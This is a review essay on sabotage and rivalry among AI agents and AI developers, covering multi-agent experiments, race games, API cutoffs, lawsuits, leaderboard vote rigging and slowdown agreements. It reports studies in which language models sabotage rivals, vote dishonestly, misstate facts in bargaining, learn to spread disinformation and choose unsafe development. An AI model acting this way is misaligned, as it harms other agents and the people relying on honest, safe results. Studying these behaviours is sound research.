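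This explanation is plausible, but even after the goal changed, members still knew that they belonged to an alliance and saw a list of their allies' papers, so they may have concluded that they were supposed to help. They may also have expected their allies to harm outsiders in return, something the calculating agents did not consider. Comparing alliances with groups that had a neutral name and no power to help each other would show how much of the harm comes from membership alone.

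The discouragement effect did not appear among the DeepSeek authors. With the same limit for everyone, they submitted nothing in 13 percent of their decisions when reviewers had to be honest and in 7 percent when reviewers could sabotage. The total quality of the accepted papers was about 8 percent higher with sabotage. Authors could see the score the last accepted paper had needed, and sabotage may have lowered that score enough to encourage them to submit.

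### Debates with elimination

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that could attack each other only in words. In ordinary debates, four leading models of the time discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, they also read that only one of them could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model rated every answer for self-praise, inflammatory language, aggressiveness and flattery. The table shows the combined rating, with higher numbers meaning more of this behaviour.

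| Task | Four agents, no threat | Four agents, threat | Four agents, threat and fair judge | Ten agents, threat | Ten agents, threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Open research question | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essay | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The threat of elimination made the debates much more hostile and boastful, especially when the task had no single correct answer. The threat also made the work worse, lowering the average factual accuracy rating of the persuasive essays from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

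A fair judge, which commented on the quality of each answer after every round, reduced the bad behaviour in every case. The essays became somewhat more accurate, but the share of correct answers in the fact-finding task fell from 20 to 10 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents agree too early and discouraged the guesses needed in a difficult search.

In all three tasks, the ratings were 22 to 42 percent lower with ten agents than with four, although Ma and colleagues conclude that group size made little difference. The drop would fit the idea that larger contests dilute sabotage, but the ten agents included six additional models, several of which were more restrained than the original four. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to put copies of the same four models into groups of both sizes.

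Insults in a debate are also much weaker evidence of sabotage than a cancelled job, because a rival whose job is cancelled loses its work, while an insulted debater can repeat its argument in the next round. The most common behaviour in these debates was self-praise, which is self-promotion rather than sabotage. The rating for aggressiveness counted criticism, although debaters are supposed to find faults in each other's arguments.

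In one version, the agents themselves voted on which answer was worst. A dishonest vote could help eliminate a rival, so it would be sabotage in the full sense. As the rounds went on, agents more often gave reasons suggesting that they were marking an opponent down to save themselves. Most votes were still probably honest, because the models that did well in them also tended to rank high in a public comparison of language models. The agents were also less hostile in this version than under the threat alone.

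### Giving up points to stay ahead

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would give up points to be ahead of another model. Each of eight models chose how many points to give itself and another model. It was then told whether it was ahead or behind, and later what the other model had supposedly chosen, and it could change its choice each time. One set of options was as follows.

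| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

Option A gave a model one more point than option B but left it two points behind the other agent, while B left it two points ahead. A model maximizing its own points should choose A, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 chose B every time. When GPT-5-mini chose B, its stated reason was that B kept its score high and left it with an advantage. Students in France similarly gave up part of a flat wage to improve their rank.

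Options C and D give the same lead as B but fewer points, so a model whose only goals are points and a lead should never choose them. Yet Qwen3-30B switched from A to C after an aggressive move by the other model. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe this as giving up four points for a better relative position, but switching to B would have produced the same lead while giving up only one point. Giving up the other three only increased the rival's loss, so the switch looks more like revenge, or a mistake, than a concern for rank.

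In another set of options, a model could widen its lead by giving up points. A score of 4 gave it a lead of 3, while a score of −1 gave it a lead of 5. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards the options that hurt the other model most, even though they lowered its own score. A score of 4 already put it ahead, so it must have chosen these options for the larger lead or the other model's worse result.

These results are only suggestive. The models were mostly small and are now old, the points were worth nothing, and telling a model that it is behind may imply that being behind matters. The models' explanations are also unreliable. Mistral Small defended option B as fair and good for both sides, although option A would have given each side more.

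### Instructions, habits and training

Among the possible causes of harm, the stated reward has the strongest experimental evidence. Kanchi changed only the reward and kept the model, task and list of actions the same, so the difference in harm must come from the reward. The wording of a goal can also make agents more generous. In the main version of Hansen and colleagues' simulation, agents never gave energy away when their goal was to maximise their own. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, one of them spent 29 percent of its actions on donations, mostly to revive others that had run out.

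The evidence that models harm rivals out of habits learned from human text is indirect. Given the same instructions and payoff, GLM-5 harmed its rival in 18 episodes and Sonnet 4.5 in 52, so the models themselves must account for some of the difference. The extra harm that alliance members did to outsiders also suggests a habit, since their stated goal gave them no reason for it. But developers first train a model on human writing and then reward it for some answers over others, and outside researchers cannot tell which stage produced the difference.

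Ramamoorthy and colleagues gave their models psychological tests for envy, but the answers do not establish whether envy affects the models' behavior. One of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers described a rival's superior intelligence as "infuriating", but a model trained on a lot of envious writing could produce that answer even if envy had no effect on what it does. On another test, the same model's self-ratings were more modest than any other model's.

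*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compared two small models before and after training them to write more persuasive sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, a simulated audience chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. After training, the models won more often but also misled people more. The share of the Qwen model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent. Across both models and five kinds of harmful content, nine of ten comparisons showed an increase. The exception was disinformation in the Llama model's social media posts, which fell.

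These models could not damage a competing message, so they mostly learned dishonest self-promotion. It is unclear whether competition caused this, because the audience always compared two messages by the same model, and training a model simply to please that audience might have had much the same effect.

Models can also learn to exploit others without being rewarded for relative performance. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model to maximise its own reward in a bargaining game against a larger model that did not learn. The small model sometimes began to misstate which side had the stronger hand, and its reward rose while the larger model's fell. Rewarding agents only for their own results therefore removes one reason to harm others but not all of them, because a lie that lowers a rival's score can also raise the liar's.

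Some researchers already train language models on relative reward. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses two-player games in which the winner receives 1 and the loser −1. An agent that learns to win these games learns to make its opponent lose. It is still unknown whether such an agent would also harm other agents in tasks that do not reward winning. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on its own score and another on the difference between its score and a rival's. They could then put both copies in Kanchi's software system under an independent reward, where neither would gain from lowering its rival's score.

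## AI developers judged by their rank

The agents in Kanchi's experiment competed because someone had written competition into their instructions. The companies that build the models compete for customers, investors and staff, and outsiders constantly rank their products, so the theory of sabotage might apply to the companies too.

### How well the theory fits

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceX (Grok). Public rankings show which company is ahead. A small lead may be very valuable, because many customers can easily switch to the best model, and some people expect the first company to build far more capable AI to keep its lead. The rivalry seems to increase effort, as tournament theory predicts. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come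 later without their rivalry.

Other features of the industry make sabotage less attractive. A developer that charges for each use of its model earns more when the model improves, even if its rank stays the same. A scandal at one developer can make customers and politicians distrust them all. Competition law can punish a company for shutting out rivals. A rival's work is also hard to reach because it sits on guarded computers. The person accused of tampering at ByteDance was an intern with access to the company's own models.

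These features can all go into the model of the shop. Let β be what a company itself loses for each unit of harm to a rival, for example through their shared reputation, and let c be the legal and other risks. With n equally strong companies, each harms any one rival by

s = (gW/(n − 1) − β − c)/k,

or not at all if this is negative. With the earlier numbers, gW is 1, so between two companies β and c must add up to at least 1 to prevent sabotage. Among four, a third of that is enough. The theory therefore predicts sabotage mainly where two companies are fighting over the same market and one of them has a cheap way to harm the other.

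### Cutting off a rival's access

Supplying a rival gives a developer a way to sabotage it. Many companies build products on models they rent from a developer through an API, which lets one program use another. If a competitor of the developer buys one of these companies, the developer ends up supplying a rival.

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude models it supplied to Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. Days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, Windsurf received less than a week's notice and said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage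 of computing power.

Refusing to sell to a competitor normally only withholds help, because it leaves the competitor no worse off than if the seller had never existed. But Windsurf had built part of its service around Claude, and losing a supplier within a week can leave a company worse off than if it had never relied on that supplier. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude probably lowered Windsurf's performance for a while. Anthropic also had something to gain, because Windsurf competed with its coding tool, Claude Code.

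It is less clear whether Anthropic acted for that gain. It may have preferred customers who would stay, as Kaplan said, although Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) notes that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. The shortage of computing power doesn't rule out sabotage either, because a supplier that is short of capacity can drop a paying customer and sell the same capacity to somebody else, while one with spare capacity would lose the revenue. OpenAI did not buy Windsurf in the end. Windsurf's executives joined Google, and the company itself merged with Cognition, another developer of coding tools.

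In August 2025 Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was "industry standard" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported that OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

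This case is closer to withholding help than to sabotage. Without Claude, OpenAI could still develop GPT-5 as if Anthropic had never existed. If OpenAI was using Claude to improve its own model, which OpenAI denied, Anthropic was also protecting its work, as Ben does when he puts a password on his customer list. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, which would limit the harm, but it did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify.

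A year later OpenAI was the supplier. On 28 August 2026 it announced that it would stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, which Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date and said it would not provide future models, including its next one, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the violations as alleged.

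OpenAI presumably feared distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a commentary from the market research firm IDC, calls this a serious risk because Cursor handles large amounts of OpenAI's output and now has the same owner as Grok. But it adds that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing the models, and that the decision strengthens OpenAI's competing tool, Codex. OpenAI could have made the same decision out of concern about distillation alone or in the hope of weakening Cursor.

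Revenge is a third possibility, given the long feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, and developers could keep using its existing models in Cursor through their own accounts. This suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to do as much damage as possible.

The damage to Cursor may have been small. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models carried only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Musk said he "couldn't care less". Both had reason to play down the loss, and current traffic doesn't measure the value of future models. Cursor already had an alternative in Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying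 models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Constantin adds that European rules on switching providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those who are dropped by one.

Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, even though Cursor now belonged to a rival developer and, like Windsurf before it, competed with Claude Code. IDC suggests that Anthropic may have valued its access to SpaceX's computing power. This is a guess, but it fits the model, because a company that depends on a rival loses something by harming it, which makes β larger.

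### Suing a rival

A lawsuit costs a rival money and takes up its managers' time, even if the court rejects it. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for $150 billion, and the case went to trial in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026). He alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. OpenAI countersued in 2025 and accused him of trying to slow it down for his own benefit, which amounts to an allegation of sabotage.

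Musk's company xAI filed two more lawsuits in 2025. One accused OpenAI of hiring away xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets. The other accused Apple and OpenAI of shutting out competing chatbots, partly through Apple's App Store rankings. The defendants denied the accusations.

A lawsuit, like Ana's report that Ben has padded his figures, can be both justified and harmful to a rival. It is sabotage only if the plaintiff would not have sued without the prospect of gaining rank. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, five years before he founded xAI, so his quarrel with the company may have had nothing to do with rank. But he first sued in 2024, when he already owned a competitor. The merits of a case don't reveal the motive either, since a company may pursue a valid claim mainly to distract a rival.

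### Votes against rivals

Public rankings give developers an easier way to harm a competitor. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard, visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A developer that could recognise a rival's answers could vote against them every time.

Huang, Nasr, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that an attacker could identify with more than 95 percent accuracy which model had written an answer (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. They worked with the leaderboard's operators on defences. Min, Pang, Du and colleagues found that an attacker could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes, including votes on comparisons in which that model did not appear (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote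 Rigging*, 2025). Votes on those comparisons work by changing other models' ratings, so those that lower a rival's rating are clearly sabotage.

Both studies show what an attacker could do, but neither claims that a developer has done it. A thousand votes would cost a large company almost nothing, so the main deterrent is probably the embarrassment of getting caught.

Self-promotion on leaderboards is better documented than sabotage. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can publish the best score and withhold the rest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and luck typically shifts each score by 10 points in either direction. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing only that score misleads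 customers and may push rivals down the list, but it does not change the rivals' own scores.

False votes blur the distinction between self-promotion and sabotage, because a developer that votes for its own model also takes points from the opponent in that comparison. If the opponents vary, the harm is spread thinly over all of them, and the main effect is self-promotion. If the developer votes only when its model faces its closest rival, each vote promotes its own model and also sabotages that rival.

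### Cutting corners to stay in the race

A developer that fears losing its place can also skip safety tests to release a model sooner. This speeds up its own work without hindering a rival's, so it is not sabotage. The victims are the people an unsafe product harms. Protecting companies from each other would therefore not stop it, but a smaller advantage for the leader would reduce the temptation both to skip tests and to sabotage rivals.

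Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this temptation in an online game. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played technology companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more. Races lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know which round would be the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

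Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. Even in the most dangerous version, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would beat a rival who always chose Safe, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback.

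Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their willingness to gamble in a separate test also did not predict what they did in the race.

The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. The evidence for this is thin, because a result this strong would occur by chance about 5 times in 100 if position made no difference, and about 11 times in 100 when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose Unsafe again.

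The rival's last choice was a better predictor. When the race was level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This could be imitation, retaliation or a fear of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole race so far.

The rules of the game may also exaggerate the effect of falling behind. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, whereas a real company in last place can still cause an accident. A player who expected to lose therefore had a reason to choose Unsafe even without any hope of catching up, because it earned an extra 1.4 points per round at no risk.

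Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. Choices also varied far more from person to person than they did from race to race for most of the models.

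Pham and colleagues then ran races with three to five companies. The table shows how often two of the models chose Unsafe from each position. In some races, the prompt also described the company's executive as someone who liked to take risks.

| Position before the choice | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-nano, risk-taking executive | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or tied for first | 20% | 63% | 84% |
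| In between | 30% | 54% | 85% |
| Last | 33% | 50% | 87% |

Without the description, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but with the description it took more when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal is mechanical, because Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies in front tend to be those that have already taken many risks. Position had little effect on how often GPT-5.4-nano took risks. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five.

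The wording of the prompt mattered much more than rank. Across seven models, changing the executive in the prompt from the most cautious type to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not have followed the game well. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22 percent of the time. These results are a poor guide to how companies would behave, but they suggest that a company using AI to plan its strategy could get very different advice depending on the model and the prompt.

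### Slowing down by threat or by agreement

If competitors take risks because their rivals do, each might be willing to slow down if the others did too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states use the threat of sabotage to hold each other back. They argue that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals could disable the project with covert interference, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning resembles Gürtler and Münster's contest, in which nobody moves ahead for fear that the others will attack the leader, although here the reduced effort is the aim rather than a waste. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold counters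 that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is, and so could miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons and whether such a standoff would be stable.

Companies can try to reach an agreement instead. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces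 for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026).

Four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the United States. Much of their case rests on the public statements of 12 September, and a court may not accept that executives who endorse the same idea have made an agreement.

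Cooperation between rivals can be good or bad for everyone else. In the original shop example, Ana and Ben each make 1 unit of effort and do half a unit of sabotage. If they agree to stop the sabotage, each saves 0.25 and the shop gains half a sale per person. If they also agree to stop working, each saves another 0.5 and still wins half the time, but the shop loses a whole sale per person. Ana and Ben gain from both agreements, but the owner gains only from the first, and competition law exists largely to prevent agreements like the second.

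But the example assumes that effort benefits the owner. If faster AI development endangers the public, it is more like the wasteful effort of lobbyists, and an agreement to do less of it could help people outside the contest. The same agreement could leave subscribers with a worse product than they would otherwise get and still make them safer. A court that considers only the value of subscriptions would miss the gain in safety, and a company that talks only about safety has an obvious interest in ignoring the loss to subscribers.

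Yildirim cites legal experts who think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety discussions, and two senators had already proposed an exemption in July. Lehane did not expect OpenAI to need one, pointing out that airlines can already share sensitive safety information. Sharing such information probably carries less legal risk than a pause, because telling a rival about a dangerous flaw doesn't limit what either company can sell.

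Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, and thought they wanted to keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". If the leading developers wrote safety rules to burden smaller companies, they would be sabotaging outsiders while cooperating among themselves. Both Gomez and the leaders have a commercial interest in how the plan is judged. A rule that applied only to the largest developers, like the audits in a bill that OpenAI supports, would be harder to explain as an attack on small ones.

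Despite the lawsuit, Anthropic and OpenAI announced together on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A company that cared only about rank would have tried to announce such a discovery alone. But neither company probably gave up much of a lead, because each had already found weaknesses of its own. Both would also have suffered if criminals had learned the methods. Rivals can cooperate in such cases and still compete fiercely for customers.
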